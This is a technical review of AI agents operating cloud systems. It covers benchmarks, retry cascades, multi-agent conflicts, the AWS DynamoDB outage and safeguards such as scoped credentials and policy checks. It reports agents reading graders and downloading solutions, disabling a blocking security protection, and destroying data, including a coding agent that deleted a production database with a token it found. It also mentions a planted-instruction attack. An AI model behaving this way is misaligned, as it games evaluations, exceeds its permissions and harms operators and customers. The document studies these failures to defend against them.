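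Gao and colleagues had a language model search the logs available for 515 of the 648 attempts for dangerous commands. It flagged 27 of 16,511 commands, or 0.16%. Of these, 22 were attempts to inspect the grading system. Another three destroyed files, including live copies of data in a database cluster and the contents of a machine that the agent wiped to make it rejoin the cluster. With the other two, agents turned off a security protection across a seven-machine deployment because one of its rules was blocking them.

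The count of five harmful commands in more than 16,000 is incomplete. Gao and colleagues kept only the positive findings, so a command without a flag may never have had a proper review. The three flags for destroying files came from two of the 18 combinations, so the audit evidently missed most of the SQLite mistakes. A rate per command is also a poor measure of danger, because an agent can delete a customer database with a single command.

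### Passing a benchmark without a repair

An agent can sometimes pass a repair test without repairing anything. A simple loop that restarts pods would pass eight of the 18 ITBench problems without any diagnosis, because a restart clears the alert. Engineers also restart services, which may be the right first step during an outage, but the benchmark counts a restart as a repair of the underlying defect.

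Clark and colleagues describe other loopholes. In AIOpsLab and ITBench, the program that causes the fault runs as a recognisable pod, so an agent can find it and switch it off, but a real outage has no such pod. Some benchmarks also use tools that create symptoms directly, for instance by dropping messages, so the system has no defect to correct and the only repair is to stop the tool. SREGym plants real defects, hides the programs that plant them, and checks the state of the system instead of the alert.

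In InfraBench, agents in eight of the 18 combinations tried to inspect the grading system. An audit flagged 22 such commands, 19 of them in the SQLite task. Most only listed folders or tests, but one agent ran the grading script and read the files that held the rewards, and another downloaded the published solution twice. Gao and colleagues disclosed this and left the scores unchanged. The audit flagged no commands for Fable 5 and three for Grok 4.5, which came second. The effect on the ranking is limited because each task counts for a twelfth of the mean, so even a zero on the SQLite task would lower an agent's mean by at most about eight points.

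In real systems, alerts and health checks serve as the grader, determining whether an incident is over. An agent with permission to edit an alert could clear it by raising the threshold, so these checks are more trustworthy if the agent cannot change them.

### Results from production

The most detailed production report comes from Kuaishou, a Chinese video company with more than 200,000 microservices. *KRCA* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent system that diagnoses failures and leaves the repair to engineers. Ordinary code first traces errors and delays from the alert through the services and selects the three most suspicious services. It then arranges their abnormal measurements into a rough diagram of possible causes. Language models then examine the evidence, with one agent coordinating others that specialize in areas such as processor load and traffic.

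Between October 2025 and March 2026, KRCA named both the right service and the right type of failure in 82% of 483 emergency incidents at Kuaishou, judged against the causes that the engineers responsible for each service later established. Most of the remaining cases involved services with missing measurements or several failures at once. The average time to locate a cause fell to 11.8 minutes, from about 52 minutes between 2024 and October 2025. Because this compares two periods, part of the gain may come from other improvements at the company or from an easier mix of incidents. The times also cover only diagnosis, so services may have stayed down for longer. Kuaishou has not released the data.

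An 82% success rate is higher than the best diagnosis score in SREGym, 72.6%, but the tasks differ. Jiang and colleagues list nine types of failure, mostly familiar ones such as an overloaded processor or a slow database query, and KRCA can look up similar past incidents. In SREGym, agents must identify details such as the exact wrong setting, and they have no history to consult.

Jiang and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison on 300 past failures. With Claude Opus 4.6 as its main model, KRCA named the right service in 88% of them, while the best of four other methods did so in 57% with the same model. This seems to contradict Lu and colleagues, who found that general-purpose agents free to choose their own queries did better than agents designed for diagnosis. Scale may explain the difference. The railway-ticket application has about 40 services, few enough for an agent to explore.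 At Kuaishou, when more than 100 services behaved abnormally, the other methods often ran out of context or crashed before answering. Jiang and colleagues had also tuned KRCA to Kuaishou's alerts, which may also have helped.

Balasubramanian (2026), in *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems*, reviewed two further deployments. XiHe, a team of agents that looks for the causes of failures in a global cloud network, handled more than 3,000 incidents in 12 months. Its developers report 94.6% accuracy and a 25.8% reduction in the time needed to find a cause. DualLane plans the work of an interactive operations agent for Alibaba Cloud's rented servers, where it has run for more than a year. Its developers report 96.5% accuracy, a median response time of 4.2 seconds and an agent error rate of 7.1%. The error rate must measure something other than wrong answers, because the accuracy and error rates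 add up to more than 100%. Balasubramanian worked from abstracts and used a language model for much of the screening, so these figures are weaker evidence than the KRCA paper.

As Balasubramanian warns, every production report of this kind comes from the operator that built the agent. The operator chooses which incidents to count, decides what was correct, and has little reason to publish failures. Other companies' reports have the same problem and less detail. *OpenDerisk* (2025) reports more than 60,000 runs a day at the Chinese financial company Ant Group, which shows that people use the system but not how often it is right. IBM Research's *Teams of agents can take the headaches* reports that adding code analysis to its diagnosis agent improved the identification of causes by 10 to 25%, but this was measured on ITBench scenarios, not customers' outages.

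Evidence about repair itself therefore comes almost entirely from test beds. Balasubramanian's review includes another test, in which de Castro and colleagues ran 900 experiments on a live mobile-phone network core managed by Kubernetes. Access to tools raised the agents' success rate from 10.9% to 61.1%, close to Claude Code's result on SREGym. All these systems are much smaller than Kuaishou's, and SREGym's largest application has only 40 microservices. Clark and colleagues themselves consider a high SREGym score necessary but not sufficient for giving an agent access to production.

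## How retries and conflicting agents spread a fault

A wrong port number stops one service, but the reactions of the programs around it determine whether the rest of the shop stops too. Some of those programs are now agents. An agent can overload a failing service by retrying requests. When several agents share the work, one may also act on another's mistake or undo what another has just done.

### Retries that multiply

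Many failed calls succeed on a second attempt, so engineers often build retries into each layer of a system. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter of its book on site reliability engineering, shows how retries multiply when each layer retries independently. Suppose the code in a customer's browser calls a front-end service, which calls a back-end service, which queries a database. If the database is overloaded and refusing requests, and each of the three layers above it makes up to four attempts, one click can send 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 queries to the database.

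An agent adds another layer of retries on top, because it receives the failure as the result of a tool call and trying again is often a reasonable response. If it makes the same call four times, the database may receive 256 queries. In general, *n* layers with up to *a* attempts each can produce *aⁿ* calls. *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter*, from the Amazon Builders' Library, gives the example of five layers with three attempts each, which multiply the load on the database by 3⁵, or 243. These are worst cases because they require every attempt to fail, but most attempts do fail when a database is badly overloaded.

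The same article calls retries "selfish", because a caller takes more of the server's time to improve its own chance of success. Amazon's engineers prefer to retry in only one layer. They make callers wait longer after each failure, which they call backoff, and add a random delay, called jitter, so that callers do not all return at the same moment. They also give each caller a stock of tokens for retries. Once the tokens run out, the caller can retry only at a slow fixed rate. (A circuit breaker goes further and stops all calls to a failing service for a time.)

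According to AWS's *Retry behavior*, the default mode of its programming toolkits combines backoff, jitter and a quota on retries. This protects the database from most of the multiplication, but not from the agent's own repetitions, because in this mode the toolkit never delays the first attempt at a request and cannot detect that a new tool call repeats an old one. If the quotas below the agent are exhausted, four tool calls produce about four queries instead of 256, but a thousand agents that each make the same call four times still quadruple the load.

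A language model can also retry in ways that a simple counter would miss. After a failed stock query, it may reword the search or choose another tool that reads the same database. A limit is more useful if it counts all the agent's calls to a service, including those with different arguments. Google recommends that overloaded services return a distinct error to signal that callers should back off. An agent may ignore the error, but the program around the model can enforce it by refusing the next call. Retrying a write action carries a further risk, because the call that seemed to fail may have succeeded.

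There is little evidence that agents' retries spread faults in production. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a catalogue of 63 documented incidents that includes runaway loops and unbounded retries. The catalogue also covers agents that only exceeded their token budgets, so the total does not show how often retries brought down a service.

### Overload that outlasts its cause

Even a slight overload can grow through retries. In Google's example, a service can handle 10,000 requests a second and receives 10,100. It rejects 100, and the callers send those again a second later, along with the next 10,100. The service now receives 10,200 requests and rejects 200, then 300 a second later. If the strain crashes one copy of the service, the remaining copies receive its share of the traffic and may crash too. The system may not recover even if new requests fall to 9,000 a second,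 because rejecting requests also takes work and the retries keep arriving.

In a metastable failure, a temporary event overloads a system, and the overload sustains itself after the event ends. Clark and colleagues built one into SREGym. They gave the services of a hotel booking application a timeout of 50 milliseconds and 30 retries, and sent 3,000 requests a second. The application handled this load until a brief burst of other work occupied the processors. Replies then took longer than 50 milliseconds, so every call timed out and its caller tried again. If all the retries fail, each second's 3,000 requests lead to as many as 93,000 attempts. Services may then spend much of their time answering calls that have already timed out, which leaves less capacity for new attempts.

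Each of SREGym's metastable problems combines a bad setting in the application, such as this retry policy, with a limit on its processor time or memory. No agent identified both causes in any run. The setting was fairly easy to find because its effects appear in the traces. The limit produces no error messages or failed traces, so an agent can find it only by reading the deployment's configuration. In one run, Codex found the limit but dismissed the application's setting as a mere consequence.

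In the runs that still restored the service, restarting the affected programs helped by clearing the accumulated retries. But a restart can also make an overload worse. Many services keep recent answers in a cache, a store in fast memory, so that they do not have to query the database each time, and this cache is often empty after a restart. Google warns that a service that relies on its cache to handle normal traffic cannot handle that traffic while the cache is empty, and recommends adding load slowly as the cache fills. Restarts were the most common write action of both Claude Code and Codex in SREGym, and an agent that restarts every copy of a busy service at once could move the overload to the database.

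### Mistakes that pass between agents

A retry repeats a request that may be correct, but agents that divide a task can also pass on wrong information. Suppose three agents share the lamp order. The stock agent's call times out, but the agent reports the lamp as reserved. The payment agent accepts the report and charges the card, and the third agent emails the confirmation. Every call after the timeout succeeds, so the shop's database now contains a confirmed and paid order that a later agent has no obvious reason to doubt.

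*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a real case of this kind, in which agents worked in sequence to estimate the probability of an event. The later agents did not check whether the earlier ones had found substantial evidence, and the last estimate was a confident one. A single system can also pass an unchecked conclusion from one attempt to the next. In the hotel repair described earlier, a summary carried over the mistaken diagnosis of Consul.

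Information can also go missing when one agent hands work to another. For example, the agent that reads the customer's note may ask another to "book delivery" and leave out the condition about Friday. The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) lists four kinds of handoff error from earlier research: missing data, references whose meaning drifts, corrupted information, and tasks that the receiving agent cannot perform.

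The most widely used count of such failures comes from Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* They read records of agent teams at work and developed MAST, a list of 14 types of failure. Human annotators who applied the list to 15 records reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model, whose labels agreed with the experts' at a kappa of 0.77, then applied the list to 1,642 records from seven systems.

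About 44% of the failures the paper found were flaws in system design, such as agents repeating steps or losing the conversation history. Another 32% arose between agents, and 24% came from missing or inadequate checks on the result. In one failure between agents, an agent operating a phone application had information about the kind of username the login required but did not pass it to its supervisor. The supervisor did not request the information and gave up on the task after several failed attempts.

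Only about a third of the failures in this count were problems of communication or coordination. The count does not measure how far each error spread, and the models are now old. The shares also depend on the sample. An earlier version of the count, based on just over 200 records and cited in *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems*, put them at 42%, 37% and 21%.

Later researchers have reused the MAST list with fair agreement. In *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), a human check of 40 failed runs matched the automatic label for the main failure in 87.5% of cases. It is less clear whether MAST covers what goes wrong in working software. In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026) collected 1,196 failures from 229 public GitHub projects and found that 63% belonged to types with no counterpart in MAST. These failures were concentrated in carrying out actions, and in tools, interfaces and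 infrastructure. The researchers also inspected 50 failures individually and judged that MAST could not describe 39 of them.

Part of the difference comes from the source material. GitHub reports include single agents, and developers are more likely to report a broken interface than a poor plan. But an agent that runs microservices depends constantly on interfaces and infrastructure, so MAST's shares are a poor guide to where it will fail. MAST's list also rests on the assumption that agents share a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studied teams whose agents work for different people and keep private information, and found failures that MAST doesn't list, such as an agent never discovering that another had the ability it needed. A company where the payment and stock teams each run their own agent could have the same problem.

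In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three people classified 536 failures of agent teams and chose exactly the same categories in only 52% of cases. All three agreed on where the failure occurred in 74%. Small differences between categories in any of these counts therefore mean little.

A common remedy is to have a second agent review the first one's work. This helps more when the two make different mistakes. If each misses one error in ten and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only one in a hundred. If they are copies of the same model with the same blind spot, both may miss the same one in ten. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, call this monoculture collapse. They also warn of conformity bias, in which agents reinforce each other's errors instead of judging independently. *Coordination as an Architectural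 Layer* includes a case in which criticism from the other agents suppressed a correct minority view. Checking against the service itself, such as querying the stock service to see whether the reservation exists, avoids both problems.

### When one agent deletes what another is replacing

Agents can also harm each other's work without getting any facts wrong. *Towards a Systems Foundation for Agentic Cloud Management* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a virtual machine, a computer that a cloud company simulates in software and rents out. Agent A has instructions to delete the machine permanently. At the same time, agent B has instructions to delete it and create a replacement.

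Suppose agent A has to remove a machine permanently while agent B has to replace it. If B deletes the machine first, A's command fails because the machine no longer exists. B then creates the replacement, and A retries and deletes it. If A deletes the machine first, B's command fails, but B notices that the old machine is gone and creates the new one, so the machine A was supposed to remove is back. The result depends on timing and on how often each agent retries.

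Someone has to decide whether A's or B's instruction takes priority, because better retry behaviour would not resolve the conflict. A could treat "machine does not exist" as success and stop, but B would then create the replacement and A's instruction would still have failed. The error message also does not show that the two instructions conflict. Nor is deletion idempotent if someone creates a new machine under the same name between two attempts.

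STRATUS prevents such conflicts among its own agents by letting only one write at a time, but that rule does not apply to another team's agents or to engineers. Li, Liu and colleagues propose CloudWeaver, a system that sits between everyone who gives commands and the cloud provider. It keeps a shared map of the resources, their dependencies, their owners, and the purpose of each recent change. Each agent session gets its own view of the map, showing the resources it owns and those shared with it. CloudWeaver updates this view as conditions change, so the agent does not have to rely on an old snapshot.

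Before a command reaches the provider, CloudWeaver checks it against the agent's view and works out which resources it would affect. It then uses hierarchical locks, which require a command that changes a resource to hold an exclusive lock on that resource and a weaker "intention" lock on everything that contains it. To create a machine in a subnet (a section of a private network), an agent needs exclusive locks on the new machine and its network card, and intention locks on the subnet, the network and the region. Two agents can create machines in the same subnet at once because both can hold intention locks on it. To delete the subnet, an agent needs an exclusive lock on it, which it cannot get while other agents hold intention locks there.

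Locks of this kind do not prevent agents from exhausting a shared resource, such as a limited number of processors. To prevent that, CloudWeaver reserves capacity. For example, if a disk can be attached to at most two machines and two agents have reserved both attachments, a third request for that disk does not go ahead. Requests for different disks do not affect each other.

CloudWeaver prepares this plan without holding any locks, since planning may take time. Just before execution, it compares the plan with the current state of the map, takes the locks and reserves the capacity. If any of these steps fails, it does not send the command and instead returns a report that names the resource in conflict and the purpose of the blocking operation. In the example, A could learn that B is replacing the machine and ask which instruction should stand.

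The simplest alternative is a single global lock that allows one operation at a time. It would prevent collisions, but it would also make teams working on different networks wait for each other, even though most operations do not conflict. Li, Liu and colleagues compared the approaches on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, with six operations from three sessions. One session set up a network, another set up a separate network, and then two sessions each added a subnet to the first network.

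Running the six operations one at a time took 33.03 seconds. Starting each operation as soon as it seemed ready took 18.33 seconds, but Azure rejected one of the two subnets because it was still changing the network for the other. CloudWeaver made only the second subnet wait and let the separate network go ahead. All six operations succeeded in 25.55 seconds, 22.6% faster than running them one at a time.

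This test was very small. The parallel run's time excludes the retry that would probably have added the missing subnet, so the comparison does not show which approach finishes all the work fastest. The operations came from a prepared sequence, not from language models with conflicting instructions, and the researchers did not report testing the delete-and-replace case. The locks described may not be enough for that case, because CloudWeaver builds each transaction from a single command. A replacement takes two, so another agent might act between them. Li, Liu and colleagues suggest a future interface that would let an agent submit a whole plan for checking.

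CloudWeaver also needs a plugin for each cloud provider, with rules for what every command affects. The researchers used formal methods to check the locking protocol and prove that sessions cannot wait for each other forever. The proof does not cover a plugin with the wrong rule for a command. The locks also do not stop anyone who sends commands directly to the provider.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

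Automation without AI agents has the same problem. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes how a conflict between two copies of one program started an outage of more than 14 hours in the company's Northern Virginia region on 19 and 20 October 2025.

DynamoDB is a database service that many other AWS services depend on. Programs find it through DNS, the directory that translates names into network addresses. A program called the DNS Planner regularly produces new plans for which addresses to list. Three copies of another program, the DNS Enactor, apply the plans independently, so that if one fails, the others can continue.

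One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the last one applied and began to work through the list of DynamoDB's addresses, but met unusually long delays. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied the latest. The first Enactor then reached the region's main entry and overwrote the new plan with its old one, because its check had been correct when made but was now out of date. The second Enactor had started its usual clean-up of very old plans, and deleted the plan the first had just applied. This removed every address for DynamoDB in the region and left the records in a state that no Enactor could repair, so engineers had to correct them by hand.

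Applying the newest plan and deleting old ones were both sensible tasks. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) makes the general point that accidents can arise between controllers even when each works as designed. The Enactors used transactions, so two of them could not change the same entry at once. The transactions prevented half-finished updates but did not recheck that the plan was still the newest. CloudWeaver's second check, immediately before execution, is meant for this kind of gap between checking a plan and applying it. With agents, the gap can be long. In SREGym, the average time to repair ranged from about six to 22 minutes, counting runs that timed out at the 30-minute limit.

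Engineers restored DynamoDB's addresses by 2:25 in the morning, but the outage continued. The system that manages the physical servers behind EC2, AWS's service for renting virtual machines, keeps a temporary lease on each server and renews it every few minutes. Renewal depends on DynamoDB, and many leases had expired. When DynamoDB returned, the system tried to renew them all, but there were so many that renewals timed out, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse", and it fits the definition of a metastable failure because it continued after the original fault was fixed. Engineers had no prepared procedure for it. At 4:14 they limited incoming work and began restarting selected machines to clear the queues, and by 5:28 the system had recovered its leases.

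The backlog then delayed the network settings for new virtual machines. AWS's load balancers, which distribute traffic among machines, tested some of these machines before the settings arrived. The tests alternated between failing and passing, although the machines were healthy. The automation responded by taking working capacity out of service until engineers switched off that response at 9:36.

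A false answer also did more harm than no answer. AWS had designed its customer support site to bypass an account-information system if that system failed to respond successfully. During the outage, the system returned invalid information instead, so the site locked out legitimate customers. An agent faces much the same problem when a tool returns a plausible but wrong result.

AWS switched off the DNS automation worldwide until it could fix the conflict and add protection against applying incorrect plans. It also announced a limit on how much capacity one load balancer can remove when health checks fail. The limit stops an incorrect health check from taking every machine out of service, though it does not make the checks more accurate.

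## Limiting what an agent can reach and change

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that provides software for car rental firms to manage reservations, payments and customer records. Later retellings differ on what the company lost, but its founder and its hosting provider, Railway, each published an account.

The founder, Jer Crane, reported in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent (Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6) was doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the system used for testing. It ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a volume, the storage where Railway keeps a customer's data. It searched for an API token, a string that a program sends to prove it may act for a customer, and found one in an unrelated file. The deletion took one request and nine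 seconds.

Crane had created the token only to add and remove web domains. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab, says the token had Railway's broadest permission level, which gave access to everything in the customer's account. Crane complained that nobody could restrict these tokens. Abdelwahab wrote that tokens could be limited to one workspace, project or environment, but that Railway had not made the choice obvious. Apart from a login scheme for outside applications, those options limit where a program can act but not what it can do there. So a token for managing the production site's domains might still have been able to delete the site's database.

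The deletion also removed PocketOS's access to its recent backups. PocketOS went back to a three-month-old copy and began rebuilding the missing bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway then restored the data from separate backups that it keeps offsite for disasters, and Abdelwahab states that the customer got everything back. Accounts that end with three months of lost data leave out this recovery. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, quotes both Crane and Railway's chief executive as saying that the restoration took 30 minutes once the two had spoken.

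Newer models have made similar mistakes. In July, Antipov (2026) reported in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("Database destroyed. I am to blame") that Claude Opus 5 had confused a production environment with a test one and destroyed a database. Backups saved only part of the data.

### Why written instructions are not a limit

PocketOS had given its agent safety rules. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had broken every principle it was given. The model generated this explanation after the deletion, so it is weak evidence of why the agent acted. The rule it quoted applied to git commands, which manage source code, and did not mention storage.

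Crane calls instructions in a prompt "advisory, not enforcing". They make some actions less likely, but no program checks the chosen action against them before carrying it out. The agent could therefore have broken the rule however well it was worded.

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu et al., 2026) measured how often models choose more powerful tools than they need. In each of 544 simulated tasks, the model had six tools that could all do the job, three with narrow permissions and three with broad ones. Six of the 11 models used a broad tool before trying all three narrow ones in more than 30% of tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 stayed below 10%, but GPT-5.2 did worse when narrow tools returned temporary errors. It chose a broad tool immediately in five tasks, after trying one narrow tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. The PocketOS agent likewise turned to a more powerful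 credential after meeting an obstacle.

Yang and colleagues told three small Qwen models to prefer narrow tools and to retry before escalating. This reduced the use of broad tools, but the effect weakened once the narrow tools had failed. Extra training worked better, cutting Qwen3-8B's rate of broad tool use from 64.9% to 27.0%. Both measures make excessive actions less likely but don't limit the damage such an action can do.

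### One delete request, five controls

The request at PocketOS contained a token, the command `volumeDelete` and a volume ID. Engineers could have stopped it at several points between the model and the disk.

A sandbox limits which files and network addresses an agent can reach. A sandbox containing only the files for the staging task would have kept the agent from finding the token. If it had also blocked outgoing connections except to a few listed addresses, the request could not have reached Railway. PocketOS's staging environment did not prevent the agent from reading other files or contacting the system that controlled production.

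If the request does reach Railway, the next control is the identity attached to it. If engineers set up separate identities for reading and writing, much as STRATUS separates diagnosis from repair, Railway's interface would reject a deletion sent with the reading identity. In the actual incident, the interface treated the deletion like any other request with a valid token. Microsoft's *Designing Secure Autonomous AI Agents with Defense in Depth* advises companies never to let an agent share its user's identity, partly so that they can later tell whether the agent or the user acted.

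Some tasks do require write access. For these, a company can issue a credential that works for one task in one environment and expires soon afterwards. The interface rejects a staging credential for a production volume, even if the agent has mistaken that volume for a staging one. Expiry could not practically interrupt a nine-second deletion, but it would have disabled a token made for an earlier domain change before the agent found it.

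Attackers also target stored credentials. Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues (2026), in *Incident Report*, describe an October attack on Railway in which intruders decrypted stored customer settings from up to about 100,000 workspaces. The attack involved no agent error, but a credential that expires in minutes is much less useful to a thief. Railway's newer connection for agents, an MCP server, issues short-lived tokens, leaves none on the user's disk, and prompts the user to choose which projects to include.

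A dry run intercepts the command before it takes effect. For this request, a useful report would name the production environment, the database on the volume and the backups that would be deleted with it. The agent might misread the report, and the report alone doesn't block the command, so a program should compare the affected resources with those the task is supposed to touch.

The last control is a policy check outside the model, which compares each proposed call with rules written in ordinary code and can refuse to pass it on. A rule against deleting production volumes would have blocked the PocketOS agent's request, whatever the model had concluded about staging. The check could also hold a call until a person consents. However, every call must go through it. The PocketOS agent used a general command-line program to contact Railway directly, so a check on its official tools would never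 have received the request. Keeping the real credential inside the checking program, where the agent cannot read it, prevents this kind of bypass.

### What a policy check gains and costs

*If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) describes a check of this kind from the data company Redpanda. A piece of code called a connector translates each call into an action, a resource and its arguments. The data owner writes a policy that sets the most any agent may do. A second policy can narrow these permissions for a particular agent but never widen them. The check then permits the call, denies it or holds it for an outside decision. It can also shorten a query before sending it and remove confidential fields from the reply before the model receives it.

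Millstone and colleagues tested prompted agents with and without the check, using four models and simulated versions of two business applications, Jira and ServiceNow. Some tasks included deliberate attacks. A run failed if protected data reached the agent or appeared in its answer, or if a forbidden change went through. With the check, the failure rate fell from 57.6% to 0.2%, but the share of runs that fulfilled the request also fell, from 79.1% to 60.9%. Many of the runs that fulfilled the request without the check had exposed protected data. When only work that was both useful and safe was counted, completion was an estimated 21.8 percentage points higher with the check.

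The evaluation covered a simplified version of the product without its controls on writing to production systems, so it is better evidence about protecting confidential data than about controlling deletions or refunds. Protected values also leaked by inference in four runs, when the agent reconstructed an exact value that had never entered its context and included it in the final answer.

AWS has offered a comparable service to all customers since March 2026 (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). A gateway between the agent and its tools blocks every call by default, and policies allow particular calls under stated conditions. This is safer than listing forbidden commands, because a command nobody thought of stays blocked.

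Someone has to write the policy that limits an agent's access. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) notes that agents typically have access to every tool, even those the task doesn't require, and that existing work has not established how to specify the right policy.

### Checking whether an action can be reversed

One possible policy is to refuse any action that nobody could undo. POLAR, a system from Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, applies this test to planned calls. An expert first writes a catalogue of the tools that change data and of what would reverse each one. Before a call runs, POLAR looks for a sequence of reversing steps and gives each a score between 0 and 1:

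- An exact reversal scores *w*, the expert's confidence in that catalogue entry.
- A reversal that works only under a certain condition scores *w* if the condition holds now, and otherwise 0.
- A compensation that leaves some loss, such as a cancellation fee, scores *w*(1 − *loss*).
- An action that uses something up for good, or has an effect outside the system, scores 0.

The sequence gets the score of its weakest step, and POLAR blocks the call if that score is below 0.80. A compensation with a confidence of 0.9 and a loss of 0.1 scores 0.81, so it just passes. POLAR never carries out the sequence, so it doesn't test whether the sequence would work as a recovery.

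Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six fairly small models in simulated customer service. They planned 150 runs for each model in each of three industries. The table compares each model's average task reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, with its average without any check.

| Industry | Models that improved | Range of changes in reward |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 4 of 6 | −0.119 to +0.182 |
| Retail | 1 of 6 | −0.242 to +0.029 |
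| Telecom | 3 of 6 | −0.060 to +0.053 |

POLAR helped in only eight of the 18 combinations. Qwen3.5-27B, which had the best airline score without POLAR, did worse with it in all three industries. In retail, POLAR often blocked returns and exchanges because the catalogue listed them as having outside effects, although customers may legitimately ask for both.

In another test, Kang and colleagues removed every kind of catalogue entry except exact reversals. The airline catalogue has none, so POLAR refused almost every change. The primary model's reward still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 with the full catalogue. Much of the benefit may therefore come from stopping a weak agent from acting at all, rather than from reasoning about reversibility. Reward also does not measure harm, so the study cannot show how many damaging actions POLAR prevented.

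### Giving each agent a narrow role

Microsoft recommends designing agents like microservices. It warns against an "everything agent" with many tools and loosely defined duties, and suggests using several agents with small roles and separate permissions. Each agent should start with no permissions, and engineers should enable actions one by one, preferably only while a task lasts.

In the lamp shop, an agent that handles refunds would have no access to the database servers. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes finer limits. The refund agent might see only the refund tool and the order lookup, and be able to issue a refund only after finding the order. Rules could restrict the refund's amount and recipient, and remove card details from the data the agent receives. If the agent hands part of the work to another agent, that agent should receive only the authority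 its part requires.

Microsoft gives no measurements to support this advice. Narrow roles limit the damage one agent can do, but they do not make the team more accurate, and dividing a job among several agents creates more of the error-prone handoffs described earlier.

### Keeping a fault from spreading

A request can pass every permission check and still do harm when the agent repeats it, or when the service behind it is already struggling. The circuit breaker mentioned earlier deals with struggling services. Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker pattern* describes a program between caller and service with three states:

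- **Closed:** calls go through while the breaker counts recent failures.
- **Open:** after too many failures within a set period, the breaker rejects every call immediately, and a timer starts.
- **Half-open:** when the timer runs out, the breaker lets a few calls through. If they succeed, it closes again. If any fails, it reopens and restarts the timer.

For example, a breaker in front of the stock service might open after five failures in 30 seconds, reject calls for a minute, and then let three through. The pause gives the service time to recover, and the limit of three keeps waiting calls from overloading it again. An administrator can also open the breaker by hand to cut off a misbehaving agent. But on its own, the breaker responds only to failed calls. The PocketOS deletion succeeded, and a refund to the wrong customer would too, so neither would open the breaker.

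Separate resource pools, or bulkheads, limit how much shared capacity a runaway agent can use. Programs usually keep a limited number of open connections to a database. If a shop's agents and its checkout share 100 connections, a looping agent can take them all and stop customers from paying. If the agents have their own pool of ten, the checkout keeps the other 90. Microsoft's *Bulkhead pattern* also recommends containers with fixed limits on memory and processor time. Bulkheads add complexity, and one group cannot use another's spare capacity. They also do not protect shared data, because a delete command does the same damage through either pool. Crane complained that PocketOS's data had no such separation, because the backups were in the same volume.

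Staged rollout limits the reach of a bad change. If a payment service runs as 20 copies that handle equal traffic, an agent can change the configuration of one copy, and ordinary code can compare its errors with those of the other 19 before the change goes further. A bad setting then affects about 5% of payments during the test. The method requires a system that can be changed one part at a time, so it does little for a database that all 20 copies share.

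### How a cap bounds the loss

Caps apply even when every call succeeds. Suppose the refund agent misreads a recall notice and starts refunding £40 orders at a rate of ten a minute. Without a cap, it pays out £24,000 in an hour. Now suppose the payment service enforces a maximum of £50 per refund and 20 refunds in any 60 minutes, across all agents. The most the shop can lose in an hour is 20 × £50 = £1,000, whatever the agent does. If nobody notices for three hours, the bound is £3,000. In general:

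maximum loss = largest amount per action × actions allowed per hour × hours until someone intervenes

This bound depends on how the service counts refunds. If the counter resets at the start of every clock hour, an error that runs from 10:50 to 13:50 falls in four counting periods, which allows 80 refunds and a loss of £4,000. The bound also depends on whether the limit covers all sessions or each one separately. PolicyLayer, a company whose software checks agents' tool calls, documents a limit of ten calls a minute for each agent session. A hundred sessions could make 1,000 calls a minute, so a shop that wants to bound its total loss has to count refunds at the payment service.

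Spending caps work the same way. TechRadar's *Cloud hosting firm Railway says recent breach leads to $740,000 in fraudulent* reported about $740,000 of unauthorised AI use through credentials stolen in the October attack. A monthly spending cap on each credential would have limited each customer's share. Engineers can also cap how many configuration changes or restarts an operations agent makes per hour.

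A low cap also delays legitimate work. After a genuine recall, the twenty-first customer of the hour would have to wait for a refund. A cap on frequency also doesn't help when a single action can cause the harm. Even a limit of one deletion per hour would have allowed the PocketOS deletion.

### When permitted actions combine

The £50 limit applies to each refund, so an agent could refund £150 on one order in three calls that each comply. A rule that adds up the refunds for an order would catch this, but the checking program would have to store earlier calls. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, points out that conventional policy engines evaluate each request separately. They can permit an agent to read a confidential file and later to send a message outside the company, without taking the first request into account when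 evaluating the second. Tallam proposes basing each decision on the whole session. Under the same proposal, when one agent delegates to another, the second would hold only permissions that everyone earlier in the chain also holds.

Permissions can also combine across agents. If one agent can change the email address on a customer's account and another can send gift cards to that address, an error or attack involving both can give money to a stranger. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) proposes looking for such combinations at the design stage.

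Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, propose forbidding any single session from combining untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to send information out or change a system. They cite a reported attack in which instructions planted in a public code repository led an agent to copy its user's private repositories to a public location. Under their rule, a session still counts as having handled sensitive data after its permission to read that data expires, because the information remains in the model's context. The rule would be hard to apply in the lamp shop, because a support agent routinely combines all three when it reads a customer's note, looks up the order and issues a refund. The shop would have to divide the task between separate sessions or involve a person.

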